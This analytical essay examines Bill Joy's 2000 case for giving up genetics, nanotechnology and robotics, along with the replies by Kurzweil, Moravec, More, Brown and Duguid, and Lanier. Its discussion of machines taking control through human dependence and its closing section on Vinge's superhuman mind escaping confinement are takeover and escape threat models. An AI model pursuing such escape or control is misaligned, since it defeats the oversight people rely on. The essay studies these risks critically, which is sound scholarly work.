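Until 1999 Joy thought that Moore's law might reach physical limits around 2010, and he could not see what would replace the silicon chip in time. That year the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which single molecules do the work of transistors, had become practical. He then expected the pace of Moore's law to last another thirty years. By 2030, he wrote, people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000.

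Joy's millionfold gain is a weaker claim than Kurzweil's. It takes twenty doublings, or one every 18 months for thirty years, which is ordinary exponential growth, while Kurzweil's fitted curve rises about a billionfold over the same period. But Joy didn't need the steeper curve, because by Kurzweil's formula, a million times the computing that $1,000 bought in 2000 is 25 times Moravec's estimate for the human brain, though only an eighth of Kurzweil's.

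From this Joy concluded that intelligent robots might be possible by 2030, and that it would be a small step from one such robot to a species that made improved copies of itself. He offered no argument of his own that the software would be ready, and admitted that in all his years of designing software and processors he had never felt he was building an intelligent machine. His career had taught him that programs are fragile and that engineers overestimate their ability to design things. He took this as a reason to expect that intelligent robots would turn out badly, but it is at least as good a reason to expect them later than 2030.

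### How machines could displace people

The passage in Kurzweil's book that troubled Joy most begins with a hypothetical future in which computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. People then either keep control of the machines or let them make their own decisions.

In the first case, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results. Society meanwhile grows more complicated, until people can no longer intelligently make the decisions that keep it running. By then they depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off would amount to suicide. The machines gain control without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it.

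In the second case, a tiny elite controls the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's labour. A ruthless elite might kill everyone else. A humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out, or care for people like domestic animals, giving them hobbies to keep them busy and treating the discontented.

Kurzweil revealed only on the following page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber". Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995 (Moen 2019, *The Unabomber's Ethics*). One of the bombs gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist, and Joy felt that he could easily have been the next target. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane. But he also wrote that calling Kaczynski a Luddite did not answer the argument, and that he saw "some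 merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

Joy was right to separate the two, and Moen later did so in more detail. Moen rejects Kaczynski's call to destroy industrial society, because Kaczynski counted every harm that technology causes while expecting people without it to bear disease stoically. Kaczynski also gave no support for his claim that industrial society must end in either extinction or a comfortable captivity. But Moen accepts Kaczynski's worries that nobody can predict what a new technology will do and that groups that hold back lose ground to groups that do not. He names Joy as an early example of someone with similar worries whose politics were far from Kaczynski's.

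The argument about dependence is weakest at its last step. People already could not switch off electricity grids without disaster, but they still control them, because engineers understand the grids and can replace them piece by piece. For the argument to succeed, machine decisions must become too complex for people to check, even with the help of other machines. Kaczynski assumed this, and Joy did not examine the assumption. The earlier steps are more persuasive because they require only that people make a series of sensible choices.

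Joy took a second account of how robots could displace people from Moravec's book *Robot*. When a land bridge joined the Americas, placental mammals from the north wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, although their advantages were slight. Moravec expected robots to have a similar effect on people in a completely free market. Robot-run industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, raising prices until people could no longer afford to live. He added that governments could tax those industries and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long while. Their survival would then depend on how long they could keep making laws that the robots obeyed.

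Joy took these passages to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgment he trusted. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This may well be true, but it does not answer Kaczynski's argument that people lose control because each change is small enough to accept. Kurzweil's prospect of merging with machines did not reassure Joy either. He doubted that a mind copied into a machine would still be human in any sense people understand, and on that view merging is another way for humanity to disappear.

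### Self-replication and small groups

Joy grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as GNR because he believed that the products of all three could copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, whereas something that copies itself every hour will number more than 16 million after a day if nothing stops it. He had worked for 25 years on computer networks, where runaway copying at worst disables a machine or a network, but copying in the physical world could do far more damage.

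He also thought GNR would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Joy wrote that knowledge alone would be enough with GNR, and he called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Companies were developing these technologies for profit, whereas government laboratories had developed most of the weapons of the twentieth century.

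In genetics, Joy most feared a designed disease like the one in Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist takes revenge for the murder of his family. This was the best grounded of the three dangers in 2000, because microbes copy themselves and biologists already knew how to alter them. Joy did not want to give up the whole field. He thought, for instance, that rice with added vitamin A was probably good if its developers took proper care.

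Joy's fears about nanotechnology came from *Engines of Creation*, the 1986 book in which Eric Drexler described "assemblers", molecular machines that could build almost any product cheaply. Drexler warned that artificial bacteria might outcompete real ones and reduce all life on Earth to dust within days, a scenario that became famous as "gray goo". Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. The philosopher John Leslie also took gray goo seriously, but in *The end is nigh* he wrote that it was probably two or three centuries away (Leslie, 1996).

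Joy based his much earlier date on Hasslacher's news, reasoning that molecular electronics would make money and that this would draw investment into the rest of nanotechnology. But a molecule that switches a current is very different from a machine that gathers raw materials and builds a copy of itself, so success with the first is only slight evidence that the second is near. Joy also cited a short protein chain that speeds up its own formation as a hint that self-replication might be easier than biologists had supposed, but the chain was nothing like an organism that could survive outside a laboratory.

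The point about small groups fits genetics and nanotechnology much better than it fits AI. One person could release a designed plague, and one laboratory accident could start gray goo. In the AI scenarios, ordinary firms and customers bring about the result by buying what works best, without any crime or accident. Self-replication would speed this up, but robots from ordinary factories could also take over markets and decisions. The AI danger is therefore harder to ban, because a law against gray goo could forbid just the devices that copy themselves outside a laboratory, while a law against drifting into dependence would have to forbid useful software above some level of ability. Joy did not propose a law of that kind.

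### How large was the risk?

Joy quoted two estimates of the risk of human extinction. Leslie put it at 30 percent or more. Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through" and remarked that people had always accused him of being an optimist. Kurzweil's phrase is imprecise, since it fits any risk below 50 percent.

Joy did not mention that Leslie's figure covers five centuries. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review of Leslie's book, quotes him as inclined to put the chance of surviving that long at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". Spread evenly, a 30 percent risk over five centuries comes to about 7 percent per century. The 30 percent also includes nuclear war, natural disease, asteroids and the loss of the ozone layer, so only part of it comes from GNR. The reviewer complained that Leslie listed these dangers one by one but then reported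 what he felt inclined to say, instead of combining their probabilities as an actuary would.

In an article published a month before the book, Leslie gave different numbers, raising a "guesstimate" of 5 percent to 40 percent because of the doomsday argument, which Joy mentioned in a footnote. If humanity dies out soon, about one in ten of all the people who ever live are alive now. If it survives for many more centuries at its present size, the share may be only one in 10,000. People who regard themselves as random members of the human race should therefore consider their being alive now 1,000 times as likely if extinction is near. Applied in full, that factor would raise a 5 percent risk to 98 percent. Leslie's 40 percent corresponds to a factor of only about 13, so he must have discounted the argument heavily. The London Review of Books' *Apocalypse not just now* treats the argument as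 a "probabilistic illusion".

Joy repeated a much smaller number from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb. Some of its physicists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and Joy wrote that a revised calculation had lowered the estimated chance to three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* traces this figure to a 1959 magazine article by Pearl Buck. The physicist Arthur Compton had told her that he would have abandoned the project if the chance had been higher than about three in a million, and that it came out slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at the Los Alamos laboratory, denied that such a probability had ever existed and said ignition was impossible.

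Even so, nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates before the first test in July 1945, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. Three of the project's scientists wrote up their calculations the following year, and laboratory measurements came only in the 1950s. Joy's number is unreliable, but he was right that the physicists risked a great deal on an untested calculation.

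None of these figures shows that GNR would probably destroy humanity. Joy argued that even the possibility of extinction called for great caution. That is reasonable, but he also recommended giving up technologies that he expected to cure diseases and lengthen lives, and whether that is justified depends on how large the risk is.

### Why he rejected shields and escape

Joy came to favor relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. Some people proposed spreading into space before disaster struck, but he asked who would be responsible for the billions left behind and whether the emigrants would take the same dangers with them.

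Others wanted defences, and Drexler had suggested a nanotechnological shield that would act as an immune system for the living world and destroy dangerous replicators. Joy replied that nothing could prevent such a shield from attacking the living world, just as immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect. He compared it with the Reagan administration's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had called the idea of a national shield nonsense because a few percent of the missiles would always get through. Joy thought that shields against engineered diseases and robots would face similar difficulties. He argued that nobody could build them in time and that developing them would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop.

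Joy wrote that the only realistic alternative left was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This conclusion follows only if he had considered every option, and he gave ordinary regulation little more than a footnote. There he cited an argument that making developers strictly liable for damage would in theory stop nanotechnology altogether, because no developer could pay for the destruction of the living world. Without strict liability, only government regulation would remain, which he found "not a comforting thought". Yet relinquishment would require governments to regulate more strictly than they ever had.

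### Momentum and choice

In the book that Joy read, Kurzweil had dismissed the idea of stopping technology. The Christian Science Monitor's *Mapping the pace of artificial intelligence* quotes him as writing that people could stop a fruitful technology only by "repealing basic realities of economic competition" and the quest for knowledge. "It's not going to happen," he added. Joy accepted the forecast of rapid progress and named much the same forces behind it: habits, desires, the economic system and a competitive need to know. But he rejected the claim that this progress was inevitable. He did not believe that society had gone too far to change course, though he added that "we aren't trying yet".

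Joy's main historical example was the atomic bomb. American physicists began work on it because they feared that Hitler would get one. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, some of them suggested stopping, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about atomic weapons. Joy suspected that the real reason was momentum, since the first test was only weeks away. He quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that the Americans dropped the bomb because "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". On this reading, the physicists could have stopped, although the example seems at first to favour Kurzweil. The project only seemed unstoppable because too few of them tried to stop it.

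That is possible, but the example cannot prove it. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, did leave Los Alamos in 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb project, and the work continued without him. In 1946 the United States proposed handing nuclear weapons work to an international agency, which Joy regarded as a form of relinquishment, but the plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Joy thought the world had missed an opportunity, but Richard Rhodes, the historian he cited, believed Stalin would almost certainly have rejected any such plan.

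The handling of biological weapons gave Joy better evidence. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme to develop them, without requiring any other country to do the same. According to the U.S. State Department's history, the announcement was meant to prepare the way for a United Nations convention banning them. Governments concluded that convention in 1972 and a similar one on chemical weapons in 1993. Joy explained the American decision by saying that these weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to copy, so an American programme would end up arming terrorists and hostile states, and he had the same fear about GNR.

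The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2013) attributes Nixon's decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. The case refutes the claim that states never give up a weapon they can build. It is less relevant to the kind of relinquishment Joy had in mind, because Nixon kept defensive research, scientists continued to study microbes, and he did not have to persuade companies to abandon a profitable product. Joy also did not mention that the Soviet Union had secretly broken the 1972 convention.

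### What relinquishment would require

Joy knew GNR would be harder to control than nuclear weapons had been in 1945. Nuclear work divided fairly well into civilian and military parts, and other countries could detect a test from its radioactivity. GNR did not divide this way, and companies all over the world were pursuing it. He wanted a verification system like the one for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering both physical sites and activity on computer networks. This was an odd model because the biological weapons convention had no inspectors, whereas the chemical weapons convention had inspectors who could visit commercial plants.

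Inspection would require companies to open up their research, so Joy suggested new forms of protection for their intellectual property. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even if they would suffer for it. As a precedent, he cited Bethe, who had called on all scientists to stop work on weapons of mass destruction. He conceded that many people would resist the loss of privacy and freedom, and that verification becomes harder as forbidden work resembles legitimate work more closely. The United States Senate had just rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, and he admitted that giving up nuclear weapons would not be politically easy either.

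Joy's own premises also make a ban hard to verify. Inspectors can look for uranium, but they would have much less to find if knowledge alone is enough to cause mass destruction. One group that evaded the ban could then be as deadly as one missile that got through a shield. Joy treated leaks as fatal to shields, yet he called verifying relinquishment a difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem.

The best defence of Joy's position is the reasoning he attributed to the Americans in 1969. If a dangerous technology is hard to create and easy to copy, the time to stop is before anyone has created it, while the work still needs skilled teams and money. This explains why Joy wanted to limit the pursuit of knowledge as well as its use, and why he thought the last chance to act was approaching fast. But it also means people would have to decide what to leave undiscovered before they knew what it was.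 Joy did not list what to relinquish, but wrote that people would understand this if they could first agree on what they wanted and where they were going.

To start that discussion, Joy had raised the subject twice at events of the Aspen Institute, a policy forum. He had also proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists had discussed arms control since 1957. Meanwhile he kept working to make software more reliable, which he still believed made the world safer. He wrote that he would be morally obliged to stop if he ever came to believe the opposite, and that he could now imagine that day coming.

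## Replies to Joy: can a technology be given up? 2000–2001

On 1 April 2000, about two weeks after his article appeared, Joy defended relinquishment in public at Stanford University, where Kurzweil and Moravec also spoke. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had organised the symposium, called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Engelbart (2000), in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, passed on the announcement, which called Kurzweil's and Moravec's scenarios surrealistic and often shocking but said their books were not the work of crackpots.

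The Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000) describes the day from the viewpoint of one of the 700 or 800 people in the audience. Hofstadter admitted that he had stacked the panel. He had invited people who already took the idea of a conscious machine seriously, because he did not want another debate about whether one was possible. The remaining question was what to do about such machines, and Joy was nearly alone in his answer. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, argued that if his own side held back, people with a different view of the world might get there first. Joy asked him whether nanotechnology was mainly offensive or defensive. According to the witness, who sympathised with Joy, Merkle avoided the question.

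Late in the afternoon Kurzweil mocked Joy with an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software because it might harm the world. The joke had a serious point, because Joy had never said where relinquishment should end. Half an hour later Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed was probably naive too, and that some caution was wise.

Moravec conceded less. Joy had warned that small groups could develop GNR without special materials. According to organism.earth's transcript of *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, Moravec replied that for that reason the possibility of stopping these technologies was "essentially zero", and that competing companies had a tremendous incentive to keep going. Over the following year Joy's critics developed this reply into several arguments, some much better than others.

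### Competition

Vinge had already argued in 1993 that competition would keep the work going even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought each advance in automation brought such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

Kurzweil had seen commercial pressure to improve technology at his speech-recognition company. Each slightly more intelligent version of the software sold better than the last. The previous version would sell for perhaps a quarter of the current price, and he could not give away the one before that. The three main surviving competitors stayed close in quality, and some firms that fell behind went out of business. He used this experience to support his claim that stopping technology would mean repealing capitalism. Moravec recalled "automate, emigrate, or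 evaporate", the slogan for American manufacturers facing Japanese rivals in the 1980s.

The argument that technology cannot be stopped assumes that each step rewards whoever takes it, that several rivals can take it, and that nobody can hold all of them back. Raj Reddy, who founded the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, doubted the first assumption. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* reports that he did not think society would invest billions of dollars in robots that exceed human abilities. Companies have since spent far more than that on AI, so Kurzweil was right about the incentive.

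A simple game helps to show whether the incentive makes the outcome inevitable. Two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to build a technology. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second. In the middle column the technology is harmless, while in the last column it lowers both payoffs by 3 if either rival builds it.

| Choices | Harmless technology | Shared loss of 3 if anyone builds |
|---|---|---|
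| Both abstain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A builds, B abstains | 4, 0 | 1, −3 |
| A abstains, B builds | 0, 4 | −3, 1 |
| Both build | 1, 1 | −2, −2 |

If the technology is harmless, A does better by building it, whether or not B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B abstains, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B is in the same position, so both build and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and here the inevitability thesis holds. Promises don't help, because each player gains by breaking them.

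With the shared loss included, if B abstains, A gets 3 by abstaining and only 1 by building. If B builds, A still does better by building too, since the damage will happen anyway. Mutual abstention is therefore stable as long as each player trusts the other to abstain, and mutual building is stable if they don't.

How much trust the players need depends on the size of the loss, L. Building always gains a player 1, but it causes the loss only if the other player was going to abstain, because otherwise the loss happens anyway. Abstaining is therefore the better choice when p × L is greater than 1, where p is the probability that the other player abstains. With a loss of 3, that probability must be more than one in three. With a loss of 10 it must be more than 10 percent, and with a loss of 1.25, more than 80 percent. If the loss is less than 1, building is better even when the other player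 is certain to abstain.

This makes Vinge's claim about frightened governments seem too strong. A government in deadly fear of a machine puts L very high and gains little by building it first. It would build the machine only if it was almost certain that a rival was about to, or if it expected the damage to fall only on the loser.

Max More, a philosopher at the Extropy Institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, argued in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that giving up a technology alone amounts to unilateral disarmament, because it leaves powerful abilities to people full of hatred and authoritarian ambition. In the game, his view amounts to subtracting 3 only from a player who abstains while the other builds, which makes building even more attractive. Joy feared a plague or a replicator that would spare nobody, and this difference over who would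 be hurt largely explains why the two men disagreed about competition.

Adding more players strengthens Vinge's case. If one builder is enough to cause the damage, p becomes the probability that every other player abstains. Suppose each of 20 rivals is 95 percent likely to abstain, independently of the others. The chance that all of them abstain is 36 percent, which is barely enough to make abstaining the better choice when the loss is 3. With 100 rivals the chance falls to 0.6 percent, and the loss would have to be about 170 for abstaining to be the better choice. The players may also disagree about the danger, and the one who thinks it smallest can then decide for everyone.

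Inspection can raise p, and penalties can reduce the gain from building. Joy's case therefore depended on his proposals for verification, which he had admitted would be hard to carry out. Competition makes a technology very hard to stop when many people can build it secretly and some of them think it safe, but it is much less of an obstacle when the builders are few, can see what the others are doing, and fear the same disaster.

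### Entanglement, dispersal and concealment

Kurzweil published his main reply to Joy, *Promise and Peril*, in October 2000. He agreed with Joy about the dangers and said he often defended the feasibility of Joy's scenarios against sceptics. But he thought giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology was impossible, and not only because of rivalry.

One reason, which von Neumann had already given in 1955, was that useful and dangerous technologies are entangled. Kurzweil again quoted Kaczynski, at first without naming him. Kaczynski had written that medicine depends on chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and on a society rich enough to pay for the equipment, so nobody can keep the good parts of technology and get rid of the bad ones. Kurzweil agreed about this entanglement and thought Kaczynski was wrong only about whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

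Kurzweil could not fully accept Kaczynski's argument that the bad parts of technology cannot be removed, because he also proposed giving up certain dangerous devices while keeping the rest of nanotechnology. Technologies that share a foundation may still differ in their final steps. A chemist who makes medicines and one who makes nerve gas learn the same chemistry, but they buy different ingredients and build different plants. This overlap is a good reason not to ban the chemistry, but a poor objection to banning nerve gas. The objection is stronger the later in development the dangerous version separates from the useful one. For an engineered disease, that may be very late, since vaccine research can require much of the same work.

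Kurzweil also argued that nanotechnology would be hard to give up because there was no central effort to cancel. He described it as the inevitable result of a trend towards miniaturisation across all of technology, with countless projects with different goals contributing to it. He said much the same about AI, which he expected to reach human level through millions of small advances, each with its own economic justification.

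For nanotechnology, this argument has the same weakness as Joy's inference from molecular electronics, because making things smaller is not the same as making them copy themselves. The engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel wrote in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000) that he spent months depressed about gray goo after reading *Engines of Creation*, but later learned that gray goo was harder to design than people had first thought. Nobody had built a self-replicating machine in the half century since von Neumann described one, and a machine able to run wild would be harder still. On this evidence, gray goo would take a deliberate and difficult project, which a ban could target.

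The dispersal argument is much stronger when applied to AI, because a company that improves its speech recognition, and then its translation, takes no step that an inspector would recognise as the forbidden one.

Kurzweil also argued that a broad ban would push research underground, where it would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation" and leave terrorists and other irresponsible people with a monopoly on deadly expertise. Max More agreed, and concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster, because only people with the most advanced knowledge could defend themselves against attacks and accidents. He pointed out that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although they were terrifying and relatively easy to detect.

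The point about defence is serious, since nobody can prepare a treatment for an engineered disease without biologists who understand it. But hidden research would probably not proceed unimpeded. Its sponsors could not advertise for staff, publish results for others to improve, or sell a product to fund the next version. By Kurzweil's own law, work cut off from markets and most colleagues should slow considerably. The concealment argument is therefore stronger for fields such as genetics, where a few people with modest equipment are enough, than for fields where progress depends on large industries.

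### The cost of going without

Kurzweil also asked whether anyone would tell millions of people with cancer that researchers were cancelling all bioengineered treatments because someone might misuse the technology. He reminded readers that a couple of centuries earlier almost everyone had lived a short and precarious life, as many people still did.

More went further, calling ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, one person at a time. He thought people accepted it only because it had always seemed inevitable. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because belief requires little sacrifice and may bring an infinite reward. He thought Joy had biased his argument in a similar way, by assuming that relinquishment would work and require little sacrifice. In More's view, a global ban had practically no chance of success and would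 mean billions of continued illnesses and deaths.

This argument is about whether people should stop a technology, not whether they can. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that technology cannot be stopped, because if nobody can stop the research, nobody will lose the cures. More could hold both views only if he supposed that a ban would stop responsible researchers but nobody else, in which case it would delay the cures without protecting the public.

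If a ban did work, the comparison could easily favour Joy. Roughly 55 million people died in 2000, about 0.9 percent of the world's population. If GNR would have prevented all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would mean the avoidable deaths of about 9 percent of the people alive. The delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than nine percentage points. If the technologies would have prevented only one death in ten, a cut of about one point would be enough. These thresholds count only people already living, and would be lower if future generations were counted too. But Joy set no date for lifting his ban, and the avoidable deaths under a permanent ban would keep adding up.

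More would not have decided the matter by such a calculation. He wrote that relinquishment might not be the right choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he valued the search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above mere survival. No forecast could resolve that difference in values. Kurzweil's cancer example, though, is persuasive mainly because he imagines a ban on all bioengineered treatments. Joy had not asked for one, although his vagueness about what he did want left him open to the charge.

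### Critics of both sides

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought that Joy and the enthusiasts had made the same mistake. *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (Brown and Duguid, 2000) argued that both sides had tunnel vision, because they watched the technology and ignored the governments, courts, markets and social movements that shape it. A longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), called their shared logic technological determinism, since both optimists and pessimists worked out where the technology was going and then decided whether they liked it.

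Their main example was nuclear power. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that households would soon run on uranium, and that a reactor the size of a typewriter would power a car. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by the end of the century. The country had about 100 in 2001, with no new ones on the way. Technical problems, costs, accidents, protests and regulation had all slowed the industry.

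Genetically modified food had seemed just as unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then European campaigners fought it in the courts and legislatures, Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds, and American grain companies turned away loads that might contain StarLink, a modified corn. StarLink's developer had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with the contaminated crops.

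These cases damage the inevitability thesis because nobody had to repeal capitalism to hold the technologies back. Buyers refused a product, neighbours objected to a plant, and investors lost interest. But the cases are less reassuring about Joy's fears. The public turned against nuclear power partly because of accidents, and against modified crops after they had reached the fields. Resistance that comes this late can correct a mistake only if people survive it. It also works best against things that consumers distrust, whereas in the AI scenarios people hand over control because they like what the machines do for them.

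Brown and Duguid also doubted the scenarios themselves. Merkle and Drexler had used simulations at Xerox to show that molecular machines were possible in theory, but nobody had explained in detail how to get from there to a working system. Brown and Duguid wrote that futurists tend to count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. They also argued that replicators depend on their surroundings, and that early artificial ones would be too fragile to survive outside a controlled environment. Finally, they were confident that computers were about as far as ever from matching the learning and language of a five-year-old. Language models have since overturned that part of their argument.

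Brown and Duguid still valued Joy's warning, and compared him to Thomas Malthus. Malthus reasoned around 1800 that over two centuries population would grow 256-fold and food production only ninefold. Population actually grew about sixfold, and food kept pace. Brown and Duguid called such forecasts self-unfulfilling prophecies, because a society that has been warned can act. This is hard to believe in Malthus's case, since farming and family size changed for many reasons besides his essay. They had better support for a second lesson, that exaggerated forecasts can do harm. They blamed Malthus's forecast for harsh treatment of the poor, and worried that exaggerated fears of technology could make civil liberties look expendable.

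Michael Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked Joy on different grounds. In the exchange *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he argued that people have always been bad at judging where technologies are headed, so they should not give one up on reasoning alone. Kurzweil also rejected Joy's remedy, but he called this argument irrelevant, saying that nobody has to foresee every use of biotechnology to see the danger in every college laboratory being able to make a new pathogen. Kurzweil had the better of this exchange, because being unable to predict where a technology leads is as good a reason to hesitate before building it as before banning it.

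Dertouzos also thought that exponential change stops when it reaches people, whose needs and passions have hardly altered in thousands of years. He concluded that the ratio of good to evil uses of a technology matches the ratio of good to evil people, which stays about the same. But Joy's argument about small groups depends only on the tools improving, because a constant share of evil people can do much more harm with better tools. If one person in ten million wants to kill as many others as possible, a world of six billion contains 600 such people, and they could kill far more with engineered viruses than with knives.

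In *One Half a Manifesto*, the computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) accepted that hardware was improving exponentially but complained that software was not. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, yet the same job ran overnight. The work often grows faster than the amount of data, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks. Large programs also accumulate old code whose parts do not fit together. Lanier joked that the future would be "a planet of helpdesks", and expected bad software to keep both immortality and designer plagues expensive.

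Lanier also addressed whether anyone can stop technological progress. He wrote that treating technology as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", and that there was no difference between machine autonomy and people giving up their responsibility. He thought particular individuals would be responsible for whatever happened. Winner had reached a similar view in the 1970s by studying large organisations. Kurzweil replied to Lanier in *One Half an Argument*, published by Edge. He welcomed the enthusiasm for computers that Lanier had left for the other half of his manifesto, and remarked that it was not always clear whether Joy's had another half.

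Lanier was right that no machine was forcing Joy's colleagues to go to work. But individual responsibility does not solve the problem in the game, where each player is fully responsible for a choice and neither controls the result. Toth-Fejel rightly cited the Amish as proof that people can choose not to depend on machines, which is a fair answer to Kaczynski's claim that dependence is inevitable. The Amish decide only for themselves, however, and their restraint has not stopped anyone else from building anything.

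### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil said that he and Joy differed mainly over how much to give up. He rejected Kaczynski's call to abandon all technology and Joy's willingness to abandon whole fields, but he accepted relinquishment "at the right level" as part of a responsible answer. He called his version fine-grained relinquishment.

His first example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology. Nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. This would not restrict most nanotechnology, because a machine that builds things inside a factory does not need to survive outside it. Brown and Duguid compare Foresight's guidelines with those the US National Institutes of Health had issued for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

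Kurzweil's second example was a ban on replicators that carry the instructions for copying themselves. Merkle had designed an alternative, the broadcast architecture, in which each machine has the equipment to build a copy of itself but must receive the instructions from a secure central server. If the operators stop transmitting, the copying stops. A bacterium carries its own full instructions, so nobody can stop an escaped one from multiplying this way. Kurzweil therefore thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect, though more dangerous in others, since tiny robots might be stronger and more intelligent than anything made of protein. He also imagined replacing the DNA in living cells with codes that nanotechnology would supply from outside.

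Engineers proposed other, similar safeguards. Drexler recommended machines that quickly stop working without an ingredient that is rare in nature. Toth-Fejel thought a replicator could store its instructions in a way that made mutation impossible, so it could not evolve beyond its limits.

These measures would help a lot against accidents but do very little to prevent attacks. Although More approved of them, he noted that less careful or less benevolent developers would refuse to adopt them. Someone who wants a replicator to spread will build it to carry its own instructions rather than receive them from a central server. The server also creates a new danger, because anyone who captures it can command every machine that takes instructions from it. Because of these gaps, Kurzweil also wanted regulation, technical defences specific to each field, and computer-assisted police surveillance. He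 mentioned the debate then under way over Carnivore, the FBI's system for reading email, and acknowledged that balancing privacy against protection would be hard. His narrow ban would therefore have restricted freedom in some of the same ways as Joy's broad one.

Kurzweil cited the computer virus as evidence that defences can work. It was a new self-replicating entity, and people had feared it would destroy the networks it lived in. Instead, programmers developed what he called an immune system, and he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit people got from computers. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses don't kill, and replied that more people write them for that reason, while everyone else takes them less seriously. He argued that the response to a lethal replicator would be far more intense. Moravec had made a similar point at Stanford, predicting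 that after an engineered disease caused "considerable damage", a thousand times as many people would work on the cure as had worked on the disease.

But defenders of computers usually learn about a virus from the machines it has already infected. In May 2000 the "I love you" virus spread from Manila and crippled computers around the world before most users had any protection against it. Users then cleaned their machines, restored their files and carried on. This method requires surviving the first attack, and people killed by a pathogen cannot be restored. A low average loss is also weak evidence about the worst case, which was Joy's concern. Brown and Duguid observed that a computer user can always disconnect from the network or switch off the machine as a last resort. People who share the air with a pathogen have no equivalent.

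Kurzweil's proposal still improves on Joy's in an important way. Under a guideline against replicators that can live in the wild, engineers know exactly what not to build, and the rest of the field can continue almost unrestricted. Each player in the game therefore gives up less by abstaining, so the agreement can hold with much less trust than an agreement to abandon nanotechnology would need.

### Is there a version for AI?

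Kurzweil took both his examples from nanotechnology. They work because a dangerous replicator has a feature that useful machines can do without. Such a feature is much harder to find in AI. The abilities to plan, persuade and design better machines would make a superhuman computer dangerous, but customers would also pay for them.

One option is to allow such machines but keep them confined. Drexler had proposed this, arguing that people could examine the results and use them safely. Vinge thought confinement was intrinsically impractical. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape in one week of the masters' time. Vinge called a human-level mind running this fast "weak superhumanity", and expected a truly superior mind to be even harder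 to confine.

The numbers make the thought experiment look more decisive than it is. Time to think does not help a prisoner if the walls have no flaw, and the masters can limit what information gets through. But a machine that communicates nothing is useless, so its owners will want to let it communicate a little, and then a little more, which makes them as much a weakness as the walls.

Another proposal is to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge thought that any rules strict enough to be effective would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted machines, so competition would favour the dangerous models. This is the competition argument again, with the same limits. An owner has a reason to accept a less able machine if an unrestricted one would endanger the owner too. But Vinge's prediction follows if owners do not believe in the danger or think that only their rivals will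 suffer.

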